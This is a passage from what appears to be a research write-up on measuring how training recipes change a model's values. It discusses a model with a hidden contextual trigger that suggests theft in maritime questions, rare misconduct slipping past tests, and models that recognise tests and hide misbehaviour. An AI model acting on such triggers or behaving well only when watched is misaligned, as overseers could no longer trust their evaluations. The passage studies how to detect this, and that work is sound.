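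Recipe C also makes the errors more different, but it changes the model's values. The average squared distance from A is 53, which is 48 more than between seeds, and the square root of 48 is about 7 points. The whole interval lies outside the margin. The planted holes may have taught the model to find problems for a reward rather than for a client. The researchers could check this by changing what the reward measures.

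The result for recipe D is inconclusive. Its errors are the least like A's, and its average score on values is only 2 points lower, but its runs vary so much that the interval extends beyond the margin. A developer who trained each recipe only once could have found D 8 points better than A or 12 points worse. More runs would narrow the interval for D's average, but the next model trained with D could still score badly on values, so the developer would have to test each model before using it.

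These intervals reflect only the variation between runs. A real analysis would also account for the choice of situations, which would widen them. All four recipes start from the same pretrained model, so comparing seeds doesn't measure how much values would vary if someone repeated the pretraining. Testing architecture or pretraining data this way would require several complete pretraining runs per recipe, which is probably affordable only for small models.

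### Conduct that the test would miss

The experiment could miss a change in behavior that appears only in particular circumstances. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans described a model his team had trained on food recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained a harmful ingredient. The model behaved normally on most subjects. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. A set of 150 situations would probably not mention the sea. The researchers can reduce this risk by including situations that resemble the data used in each training recipe, though they may not know which feature of the data matters.

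Rare misconduct is also hard to detect. If a model behaves well in all 900 answers about one kind of conduct, its true rate of misconduct could still be about 0.3%, even if the answers are independent. Evans told Qureshi that a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour could do a lot of harm in a product with a billion users. A change of that size would fall within a margin of 5 points and go undetected.

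A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Kaplan's questions looked artificial, and two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Their artificiality doesn't seem to have affected the results much, since the questions that looked most like tests showed just as much change as the others. But Kaplan's models had no reason to hide anything, and the study didn't test deliberate concealment. If recipe C taught a model to recognize planted holes, the model might also learn to recognize planted ethical dilemmas, and report every hole in the experiment but not in a client's code.

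Researchers could mix situations from real use into the tests, with the users' permission, and check whether the models behave worse in those. They could also compare the models' activations with their answers, as Kaplan did. If a model reports every hole in the test but its activations have moved further towards deception than those of a matched model trained on harmless data, it would deserve a closer look before it reviews anyone's work.
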